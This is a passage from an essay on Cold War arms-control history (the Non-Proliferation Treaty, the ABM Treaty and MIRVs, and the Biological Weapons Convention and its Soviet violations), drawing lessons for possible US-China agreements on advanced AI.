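| III | Accept safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material; export such material only under safeguards | Non-nuclear members for the safeguards, all members for exports |
| IV | Respect every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and share equipment and knowledge | All members, especially those with the technology |
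| VI | Negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", and towards nuclear disarmament | All members, but mainly the five |

Under the safeguards, a government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that none has gone missing. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept these inspections. The Soviet Union, which had refused to let foreigners in three times a year to look for secret tests, helped write a treaty that subjects other countries to routine inspection. Breaches by non-nuclear states are also easier to identify. A non-nuclear state that builds a bomb has plainly broken Article II, but Article VI sets no deadline and no number of weapons, so the five can negotiate for decades and say they are complying.

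### Did mutual vulnerability make the treaty possible?

Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the treaty to mutual vulnerability and a common interest in limiting other countries. The common interest fits the historical record much better.

Rusk was exploring a ban on transfers in 1962, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was still catching up in long-range missiles when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. In 1965, with talks on non-proliferation under way in Geneva, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told other departments that the country still had the nuclear superiority it had in 1963, and gave this as a reason a complete test ban would be safe. So at least some American officials thought superiority made agreement easier.

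The Soviet nuclear force was much smaller than the American one, but it could still have destroyed American cities, as the Cuban crisis had made vivid. Because both superpowers were vulnerable, each had reason to fear other countries' bombs, since a small nuclear war could draw it into a big one. Sherman Kent, a CIA official, thought Moscow should dread a nuclear-armed China for this reason. If China attacked an American ally, the Soviets would have to choose between watching the United States crush China and joining the war. American vulnerability also gave European allies a reason to want their own bombs, because they could doubt that Washington would risk its cities to defend theirs.

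This loose kind of vulnerability probably helped, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not depend on a shared theory of it. The treaty took no weapons from either superpower, so neither had to decide how many the other could safely have. The timing better fits Gavin's argument about political accommodation. West Germany was the main obstacle, and progress came when Washington gave up the plan Moscow feared.

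The treaty also worked without France and China, two of the five recognised nuclear powers, which did not join until 1992. France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it had signed, while China denounced the treaty as a superpower scheme to keep a monopoly. Their absence weakened the treaty, and China is widely thought to have helped Pakistan towards the bomb in the 1980s. Still, an understanding between two governments was enough to start a nearly universal treaty. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that arms control was much easier when two superpowers could lead and others would follow.

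### Restraint for whom?

Critics have always said that the treaty disarms weak states so that strong ones can stay armed. India refused to sign for this reason and exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The record on Article VI gave critics plenty of support, as the world's stock of warheads grew from roughly 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. It has since fallen to around 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended.

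Supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sometimes concede that it helps the major nuclear powers stay dominant. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* urges Washington, Moscow and Beijing to revive their cooperation partly because the system has protected their dominance for decades. It distinguishes "vertical" efforts to limit existing arsenals from "horizontal" efforts to stop new countries from getting the bomb. The treaty is strict about horizontal efforts but vague about vertical ones.

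The best reply is that only nine states have nuclear weapons today, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, only China and (almost certainly) Israel had the bomb by 1973. India followed, South Africa built a few weapons and later dismantled them, and the other four never built any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test.

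The treaty does not fully explain this. American protection made a bomb less necessary for West Germany and Japan, nuclear programmes were expensive, and the forecasts may have been too high. But the treaty plausibly helped. Critics tend to miss that many countries were content to go without nuclear weapons as long as their neighbours did too. For them the treaty was a form of collective restraint, with inspections to assure them that others were complying, even though the superpowers had exempted themselves.

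The two kinds of restraint are also connected. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued in 1965 that a complete test ban would make it easier for other countries to give up the bomb, by showing that the nuclear powers would accept limits too. Senior officials made a similar case to President Carter in 1978, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. A complete test ban was not opened for signature until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

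### Keeping dangerous AI from others

The obvious AI counterpart would be a pact in which the United States and China agree to keep certain dangerous capabilities, such as expert help with biological weapons, from spreading to others. The history of the 1960s suggests that they could agree on this while still racing each other. They would need to fear the same outsiders, or at least be willing to address each other's fears in exchange, as Washington and Moscow did over China and West Germany. Each might have to limit what it shares with its own allies. They would not need to agree on what a safe balance between them would be, so Boudreaux and colleagues ask for more than this kind of pact requires.

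An AI non-proliferation agreement would be harder to enforce. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that a non-proliferation regime could "bottle up" a technology as widespread as AI, and too many countries would have to take part. Inspectors can weigh plutonium to find out whether any is missing, but they would have no such test for a copied model. The nuclear treaty could also use a test explosion to decide which countries already counted as nuclear powers. Because the value of AI rises by degrees, as Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers, any similar line would be arbitrary, and countries just below it would have a strong reason to rush to cross it.

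Those countries would also want something in return. Hatz describes an "NPT+", proposed by Emery-Xu and colleagues, that would allow a limited spread of advanced AI under agreed norms of use and share the benefits more widely. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", the leading states would deny essential inputs such as advanced chips to countries that stay out, but would also commit to sharing benefits and regulating their own most capable systems. That last commitment goes beyond the bargain of 1968 and would require the leading powers to start restraining themselves. A pact without it might keep a dangerous model away from a terrorist group, but would not stop the United States or China from building superintelligence.

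## The first limits on missiles and missile defences, 1967–1972

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not limit the American and Soviet arsenals. The two governments first agreed to limits in 1972, after starting with opposite ideas about which weapons were dangerous. In June 1967 President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. The Soviet Union was building anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to shoot down incoming missiles, around Moscow. Johnson hoped to avoid an expensive American response. Over lunch on 23 June his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade Kosygin that such defences would intensify the arms race.

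Kosygin thought the trouble came from offensive weapons. The State Department official Read wrote in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* that Kosygin was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, and that Kosygin complained of a "commercial approach" to the problem. Johnson and McNamara insisted that they wanted to limit both kinds. Kosygin was willing to consider the two together but wanted to deal with Vietnam and the Middle East first.

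The setting may not have helped. That August, a Soviet contact suggested that the large audience had inhibited McNamara, and his American listener added that lunch had ended before McNamara finished, according to a record released by the National Security Archive. But Kosygin had held the same view for months. In February he had told reporters in London that defences that deter an attack do not cause arms races and help to prevent annihilation, according to a press clipping in the CIA's files.

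### How a shield can threaten the other side

The American argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 80 per cent of the victim's. The victim keeps 200, which is just enough to deter. The other side then builds defences that can stop half of any retaliation. Only 100 warheads would arrive, so the threat no longer deters. To land 200, the victim needs 400 survivors, and to have 400 survivors it needs 2,000 warheads at the start:

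200 ÷ (0.2 surviving × 0.5 getting through) = 2,000

The side that built the defences faces twice as many warheads as before and has a reason to add more missiles and interceptors. If neither side builds defences, each can deter the other with 1,000 warheads. Limits on defences can therefore make both sides safer, although they leave both populations exposed to attack.

A small missile defence also favours whoever strikes first. A hundred perfect interceptors would stop a tenth of a full attack by 1,000 warheads, but half of a retaliation by 200 surviving warheads. Cameron (2025) notes in *Negotiating Primacy* that this is why classical arms control theorists sought limits on defences able to absorb a "ragged retaliatory" blow.

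McNamara's remark about cost, which Kosygin found distasteful, was essential to his argument. If interceptors were much cheaper than the warheads they stopped, the defender could keep adding them and eventually win the competition.

Whether a side needs to respond to missile defences also depends on how many weapons it can spare. A side that expected 600 missiles to survive a first strike could lose half of them to defences, still land 300, and not need to build anything. By the end of 1967 the United States had about 2,200 missiles and bombers, so it could perhaps have ignored a modest Soviet defence. But military planners on both sides assumed the worst about each other, and a government that does so will respond to defences long before it has to.

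### How the idea reached Moscow

Soviet specialists knew the American argument well before Glassboro. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the argument to a network of American strategists and scientists who developed the theory of arms control around 1960. Some of them took the theory into government and discussed it with Soviet colleagues. Many of these discussions took place at Pugwash, a series of unofficial conferences for scientists from both blocs and a forerunner of today's expert dialogues on AI. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. A smaller Soviet-American group under Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, began meeting in 1965 and continued for ten years. Adler calls the American expectations the "seed" of the ABM Treaty.

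Matthew Evangelista makes a related case in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), with more attention to the Soviet side. He argues that few outsiders could reach the leadership of a closed, centralised government, but a scientist who did could have a large effect. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, argues that learning helped to produce agreements, which then led to more learning.

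The Soviets understood the case against missile defences but at first rejected it. An American briefing for NATO allies, *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967), reported in March that Soviet officials and scholars had heard the argument at Pugwash meetings and understood it well enough to publish rebuttals.

At a three-day meeting in Moscow that December, recorded in the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, Doty opened by arguing that the two sides could usefully discuss specific limits only if they shared a view of the problem. RAND now makes a similar claim about AI. Doty wanted the two sides first to agree on what was driving the arms race. The Americans explained that each side armed itself because it feared the other's preparations, and that defences made this worse.

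The Soviet scientists resisted much of this. The engineer Anatoly Blagonravov imagined a perfect screen in the atmosphere that would paralyse an attack, and said everybody would think it a good thing. He conceded that defences might affect how many missiles a rival built, but doubted that they affected the missiles' quality. Alexander Shchukin, a radio expert, argued again, at length, that it was moral to improve defences at any level of armament. The chairman, Mikhail Millionshchikov, recalled hearing Ruina propose a ban on defences in 1964. He said the Soviet participants could not have put such a ban to their own public, or even to themselves, because the destruction of the Second World War was so fresh in people's minds.

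The Soviets thought the Americans had changed. Several welcomed the Americans' willingness to discuss offence and defence together, which Shchukin called new and hopeful. Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, admitted that at Udaipur the Americans had only begun to work out what defences would do. The meeting ended with a list of questions for further study, including how to limit defences and how to compare them with offensive missiles.

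By late 1969 the Soviet position had shifted. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, worried in the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki that ABM systems were destabilising. Two years later Shchukin, by then a member of the Soviet delegation, proposed that the treaty ban defences of a country's whole territory. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, told Washington this was evidence that Moscow accepted the "theory of mutual deterrence".

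Shchukin's change of position is the most striking evidence for Adler's account, but it is hard to interpret because a negotiator speaks for his government. Semenov was also worried about an American system that threatened Soviet missiles, and it is easier to worry about that than to accept that one's own cities should be undefended. Smith's colleagues suspected that the Soviets had proposed a broad ban to avoid precise limits on radars and future technology. The scientists had given Soviet officials terms for discussing missile defences with Americans. The records of their meetings cannot show whether those terms changed Soviet policy or only helped to explain a change made for other reasons.

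### Reasons that needed no theory

The Soviet Union had other reasons to accept a ban on missile defences. By August 1970, CIA analysts had noticed that the Soviets had cut back their plans for defending Moscow, probably because they recognised that an attacker could overwhelm the system or exhaust its interceptors. Adler himself lists further Soviet motives in a note: the Americans were ahead in technology, a treaty would confirm that the Soviet Union was an equal, and the savings could go to the civilian economy. A government with a weak missile defence and a rival that might build a strong one could gain from a ban even if it did not accept McNamara's theory.

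American policy did not follow the theory either. In September 1967, three months after lecturing Kosygin, McNamara announced that the United States would build a light missile defence of its own, aimed mainly at China. Ruina told the Moscow meeting that opponents of the system had found it hard to argue that Americans should hold back while the Soviets built theirs. Johnson wanted a treaty partly to escape this pressure. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018), he feared that conservatives would punish him if he limited American defences while the Soviets did not limit theirs.

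Kosygin eventually agreed to talks, but Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, on the eve of the announcement. Richard Nixon then became president, and in March 1969 his administration proposed Safeguard, a missile-defence system with a dozen sites. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, expected American electronics and computing to produce a far better system than anything the Soviets could build. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had attended the Moscow meeting in 1967. In May 1969 he nevertheless told Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviet ability to retaliate and might weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. His first reason contradicted the theory of strategic stability, which treats a rival's ability to retaliate as a source of safety.

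Congress did more than Moscow to change the American position. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase of Safeguard, and the vice president broke the tie. Senators worried about the arms race, the power of the arms industry and whether the system would work. Two of Kissinger's staff wrote in January 1971 that four Safeguard sites would save only about ten American missiles from the worst attack they foresaw for 1979.

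Laird concluded that he would not get his dozen sites soon. Maurer shows that Laird and his deputy, David Packard, then began to favour a strict treaty, because it would hold the Soviets to the low level that Congress would allow the United States. Smith and the State Department wanted low limits because they thought defences destabilising. The two camps supported the same proposal for opposite reasons, and Maurer calls their compromise partly a "creative misunderstanding". When Congress later seemed willing to pay for more sites, Laird and Packard tried to loosen the limits again.

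Brendan Green goes further in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020). He argues that American leaders doubted that mutual vulnerability would last, and used arms control to move the competition towards areas where American technology gave them an advantage. The editors of the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) likewise conclude that both superpowers sought an advantage. This revisionist history makes it hard to believe that two governments converted to mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that each stays safe because neither could survive a war, and then wrote it into law. (Mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, takes its name from the doctrine.)

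As Maurer acknowledges, the revisionists have better evidence about Washington than about Moscow, because few Soviet records are available. Even on their account, the ideas had some influence, because the case against missile defences helped to turn American scientists and senators against Safeguard. The strategist Herman Kahn complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who usually spoke in public on defence opposed the system. With the Senate evenly divided, this opposition may have determined how much the United States could build, and so what Laird was willing to give up. The theory's clearest effect may have been on American politics, although its proponents also hoped to persuade the Soviets.

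### The agreements of May 1972

Early in the talks, in April 1970, the Americans made the decisive offer, partly by accident. They proposed that each side be allowed to defend only its capital. Nixon and Kissinger may have expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped them fund Safeguard. The Soviets, who were already defending Moscow, quickly showed interest. Congress did not want to pay for a site at Washington, so the Americans had offered a limit that suited the Soviet programme better than their own. The following year, Kissinger told a member of the delegation that he could not understand how it had happened.

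The White House spent much of 1971 trying to back out of its own proposal. American negotiators proposed four missile-defence sites for the United States and one for the Soviet Union, then three to one, then two to one. The Soviets thought the first ratio absurd and kept asking why the Americans would not return to their original proposal. Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites", but he wanted to keep the demand because the administration had asked Congress to fund the sites and because the demand put pressure on Moscow.

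In April 1972, on a flight home from a skiing trip in Lapland, two Soviet officials and Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, worked out a compromise that let each country defend its capital and one missile field. A few days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read it out to Kissinger in Moscow as an American proposal. On 26 May, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which contained these limits and had no end date, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years.

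| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence sites | 2 | 2 |
| Interceptors at each site | 100 | 100 |
| Launchers for land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, at most | 44 | 62 |
| Long-range bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads on each missile | No limit | No limit |

The ABM Treaty also banned any defence of the whole country, and any system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The negotiators took great care over radars because limits on them would give warning if one side was preparing a nationwide defence. A country could build interceptors fairly quickly, but the large radars needed to guide them took years to build and were hard to hide. Each country would use its own satellites and other equipment to check the other's compliance, and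 promised not to interfere with the other's equipment. A joint commission would deal with complaints.

Neither side had to let inspectors in, a requirement that had been the obstacle to a full test ban. The two sides chose what to limit largely based on what satellites could see, such as silos, submarine yards and large radars.

### The warheads left out

Satellites could count missiles but not the warheads on each one. In 1970 the United States had begun deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), which separate in flight and strike different targets. The Interim Agreement counted each of these missiles as one launcher, the same as a missile with a single warhead. At the 1967 meeting in Moscow, Wiesner had pointed out that the two kinds of missile would not have the same military effect, but he still thought launchers were the only feasible thing to count.

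MIRVs undermined stability in the way the American theory predicted. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker would need 2,000 missiles to destroy the other side's 1,000, twice as many as it has. If each carries three, 667 missiles are enough, and the attacker keeps 333 in reserve. Each country then has a reason to fire first, even though both have stayed within their limit on launchers.

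In 1970 the two sides discussed a ban on MIRVs. The Americans proposed to prohibit testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. They had already tested their own MIRVs, so a ban on tests would have preserved their lead. The Soviets, who had not tested theirs, proposed to prohibit production and deployment but allow tests. This would have let them catch up, and the ban on production would have been hard to verify. As in the argument over the Baruch Plan, each government offered terms that suited its own position.

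The United States had reasons to prefer no deal on MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target. Kissinger told Nixon in 1969 that a ban would limit the warheads available for retaliation. In May, *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972), an American document, remarked that the Soviets could eventually catch up in MIRVs, while the United States could not match their number of missiles and would be in no position to race in missile numbers until 1978. The United States made up for the gap with extra warheads on its existing missiles.

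American officials had justified MIRVs as a way to get through Soviet defences. In Moscow in 1967 George Rathjens, another of the American scientists, called multiple warheads "our response to ABM". If that had been the main reason, the ABM Treaty should have made most of them unnecessary, but the United States kept deploying them. This is strong evidence for the revisionists, because deployment went against the theory but served American advantage, although planners could argue that they needed insurance in case the Soviets broke the treaty. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs from the mid-1970s, on larger missiles that could carry more of them. By 1990 each side had more than 10,000 strategic warheads.

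### A definition in 1990, and what happened to it

The two governments did not publish a shared definition of strategic stability until 1 June 1990, eighteen years after their first agreement to limit missiles. In a joint statement in Washington, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev promised to seek agreements that would remove incentives to strike first and make forces more likely to survive an attack. They also wanted fewer warheads on each missile, in effect admitting that leaving MIRVs out of the 1972 agreement had been a mistake.

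The statement was vague about defences, calling only for an "appropriate relationship" between offence and defence, because the two governments still disagreed about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for advanced missile defences, some of them in space. Reagan's lawyers had tried to reinterpret the ABM Treaty so that the United States could test and deploy such systems. Twenty-three years after Glassboro, the two sides had swapped positions, with Moscow defending limits on missile defence and Washington looking for ways around them.

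The shared definition still had practical results. The START treaty of 1991 cut both arsenals, and START II, signed in 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But in December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left in June 2002. The next day Russia abandoned START II, which had never taken effect.

Bush's advisers called the treaty a relic of the Cold War and worried about missiles from Iraq and North Korea. The theory behind the treaty was about two large rivals and barely covered a third country with a handful of missiles. A shield that could stop ten North Korean missiles would do almost nothing against Russia, but Russian planners had to consider that the United States might expand it. Shchukin had raised the same difficulty in Moscow in 1967, when he said that a light defence aimed at third countries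 was bound to be ambiguous.

The Americans left the treaty under a clause that let either side withdraw at six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Maurer reports that Laird's allies, who hoped to build large defences one day, had insisted on the clause over the objections of Soviet negotiators and of Americans who thought it unnecessary. The 1972 compromise lasted thirty years partly because people with incompatible long-term aims could sign it, and the clause provided a way out when one set of aims prevailed.

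The United States and Russia kept agreeing to limit offensive weapons for a while after they stopped sharing an idea of stability. In May 2002, while the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was under way, they signed a treaty to reduce deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550. Its preamble recognised a link between offensive and defensive weapons, but the treaty set no general limit on missile defences. In 2021 the two governments extended it for five years, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, which left the two largest nuclear arsenals with no treaty limits.

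### How much agreement was enough

The two sides began formal talks without a shared theory of stability, but they first had to agree on an agenda. American scientists had once proposed talks on defences alone. Kosygin would not accept this, and the Americans came to agree that the talks should cover offensive weapons too. The Vietnam War and the invasion of Czechoslovakia also delayed the talks for more than two years after the Glassboro summit.

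To sign the ABM Treaty, both governments had to share a narrow belief that a nationwide defence was not worth having if the other side would also give one up. Soviet officials could hold that belief because they feared American technology, Laird because he could not get the money, and Smith because he accepted the theory. They did not have to persuade each other of their reasons. Each government also had to think the terms were roughly equal, which is why the American demand for four sites to the Soviet Union's one failed.

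The two sides developed much of their more detailed understanding through bargaining. In November 1971 the Americans wanted to cover future technologies such as lasers, and Shchukin objected that no serious treaty had ever prohibited something unknown. By February 1972 the delegations had written a joint statement requiring discussion of any system based on new physical principles. They also worked out a definition of an ABM system, but until just before the Moscow summit in May they were still arguing about how powerful other large radars could be. The leaders at Glassboro could not have settled such questions in advance, because they arose only when officials tried to write a text.

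This case therefore counts against a strict version of the RAND claim, in which a shared concept has to come first. It is more consistent with a weaker version. Years of discussion had made the American argument familiar to Soviet specialists, so when their government had its own reasons to limit defences, they already knew what the Americans would want to discuss. But both sides still deployed MIRVs, which were harmful according to the theory but which each government believed it needed.

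## The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, about six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty. The convention is more sweeping than that treaty, as it bans a whole class of weapons for every member. The United States was already destroying its stock, but the Soviet Union had just approved a huge expansion of its own programme, which it hid for the next twenty years.

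### Why the United States gave up its weapons

Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological programme, which dated from 1943. He asked for nothing in return, which was unusual. Lamberth and Scharre find that states mostly keep arms-control agreements because they fear rivals will respond to a violation in kind, and they cite a study of 48 wars which concluded that unilateral restraint is rare.

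Nixon could act alone at little risk because biological weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear ones. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and the wind can carry them back over the attacker's own troops. If an enemy used biological weapons first, the United States could threaten nuclear retaliation. Germ weapons were also cheap. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued to Kissinger, a former colleague, that by perfecting them the United States would show poorer countries how to threaten American cities.

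The United States was also under diplomatic pressure. It had never ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of gas and germs in war, and its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn criticism. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarises a letter to Kissinger in which the American ambassador to the United Nations warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the policy remained unsettled.

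### What the convention bans

Diplomats had always negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the United States and the Soviet Union then settled the final wording between them and dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification.

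The convention bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. They may still work with dangerous germs for protective or other peaceful purposes, so a laboratory can lawfully grow anthrax to test a vaccine. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell forbidden uses of the technology from permitted ones, a problem of low distinguishability. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Soviet scientists often did offensive and defensive work in the same institutes.

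The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders rejected inspections, as they had in the test-ban talks, and the Americans did not insist. They had given up their own weapons without asking whether the Soviets would do the same, and they still had a nuclear deterrent if the Soviets cheated. That deterrent reassured American officials about the question Jervis raises of how badly a state would be hurt if it were exploited.

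### The Soviet programme

Leitenberg dates the Soviet decision to expand the biological weapons programme to the end of 1971, a few months before the convention was signed. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some facilities belonged to the defence, health and agriculture ministries, and others to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy director until he defected in 1992, told Congress that it alone had about 32,000 employees and made up more than half the programme (*Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, 1999).

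Soviet scientists used new genetic engineering techniques to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics or escaped standard medical tests. But Leitenberg reports that the stockpile in 1990 still consisted of unmodified strains, and that Soviet bombers could not deliver them to the United States beyond Alaska. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) describes a plan to follow nuclear strikes on American cities with waves of plague. Leitenberg's evidence indicates that the Soviets never had the means to carry out this plan, and that the likely targets were in Europe and China.

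In the spring of 1979, workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours, and spores drifted over the neighbourhood. Soviet reports counted 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 77 confirmed cases of inhaled anthrax and 68 deaths, from a release that may have weighed only a few milligrams. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

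The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 but had no right to inspect the site, and American experts disagreed about whether the meat story was plausible. Meselson thought it was. Outsiders confirmed the violation only in 1992, thirteen years after it had filled hospitals in a large city. Meselson led a team there that year and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound.

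By then the secret was coming out anyway. The director of a Soviet weapons institute defected to Britain in October 1989, and American and British leaders and diplomats raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times in 1990 and 1991. Gorbachev denied it existed, although Politburo papers prove he knew about it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents internal documents in which Soviet leaders debate how to handle the cover-up.

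In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, under American pressure, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until March of that year. Russia agreed in September to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but its negotiators dragged out the talks on access until they collapsed in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin the government again claimed that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive. The military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016.

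### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

The Soviet papers on the original decision remain secret, so the evidence about motives is indirect. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had all attended KGB briefings on the supposed American programme. The lesson of the briefings was that the Soviet Union had to have its own programme. Some found this crude, but others may have believed it.

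American openness did little to reassure Soviet officials who doubted Nixon. Reporters watched the army destroy its germs and munitions. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, but he complained that the visit was superficial. A tour of the army's former laboratories could not disprove the suspicion that it had moved the work to universities and drug companies.

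The United States also gave Moscow reasons for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its germ programme. The CIA and Nixon's national security staff found out only in early 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year. Raymond Garthoff, who had helped to negotiate the missile agreements, asked in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

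Specialists have given different accounts of how the deception affected the Soviet programme. In their 2012 history of the programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that it may have led to a massive expansion of anthrax production. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, says more mildly that it may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention, citing interviews with former officials and scientists.

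These judgements can all be right, since false reports could have made the programme bigger without causing it. The messages arrived before the Soviet decision at the end of 1971, but they do not appear in the Central Committee papers that researchers have seen, which begin only in 1986. Soviet intelligence also never found a site for the imaginary American programme. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the Americans had stopped, but may not have told anyone else.

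Some people in Moscow had reasons to want the Soviet programme whatever the Americans were doing. In the late 1960s it was producing so little that the military command considered closing it, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's renunciation may have strengthened the doubters. Then Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to Brezhnev, began to argue for it. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody in the party leadership would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He probably argued that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new germs, a threat that was useful to him and his military allies whether or not it was real.

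### The same words, different beliefs

Soviet leaders who sincerely believed the Americans were cheating would have endorsed the ban without thinking restraint was mutual. They would have been like hunters in a stag hunt who suspect the others have already left. Thorough inspections of American laboratories might have changed their minds.

Soviet leaders who knew that the Americans had stopped would have had a different reason to cheat. Zilinskas argues that the new weapons were attractive partly because no enemy would know about them or have defences ready. On this account, American restraint made cheating more rewarding, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If so, proof of American compliance would not have deterred these leaders, and only a serious risk of exposure could have.

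Soviet officials probably held both beliefs, in different offices. The Soviet Union classified its biological weapons programme more strictly than its nuclear weapons, and very few officials knew it existed. The people who made the decision had better access to intelligence than the scientists at the briefings, so it is somewhat more likely that they wanted an advantage than that they were deceived, though the evidence does not rule out honest fear.

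On either reading, two governments signed the same text without sharing the belief behind it. This is evidence against RAND's claim if it means that governments need a shared belief to sign an agreement, but evidence for it if it means that they need one to comply. The ABM Treaty also had supporters with incompatible aims, but both governments thought the trade was worthwhile, and each could check the other's compliance by satellite. The biological convention had neither safeguard. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 history as calling American intelligence on the Soviet programme in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value".

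Critics who say that China would cheat on an AI treaty therefore have a precedent. Chinese officials could also take a warning from this history, because American agencies spent more than a year pretending that their own government was breaking its word.

Nearly 190 states have joined the convention, and most appear to have complied. Iraq, which signed in 1972 but did not ratify until 1991, made biological weapons in the 1980s, and South Africa ran a secret programme while it was a member. CNAS nevertheless counts the ban among the most successful arms-control agreements. It constrained even the Soviet Union, which had to hide its biological weapons and so could not use them to deter anyone.

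But the convention's success owes much to the kind of weapon it banned. Lamberth and Scharre argue that bans work best on weapons that armies do not especially value, and most governments had never built biological weapons and did not much want them. The leading powers value AI much more.

### The failed protocol of 2001

Yeltsin's admission, and the discovery of Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War, persuaded members to try to add verification. They negotiated in Geneva from 1995, and in 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would declare their most relevant sites, such as vaccine plants and biodefence laboratories. A new international body would visit some of these sites at random and could investigate suspected violations anywhere.

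On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text. He said it would not catch cheats and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". American drug companies had lobbied hard against random visits. A company may spend years breeding a useful microbe and learning how to grow it. An inspector who took a sample could grow more of it, so a single visit could give away the product.

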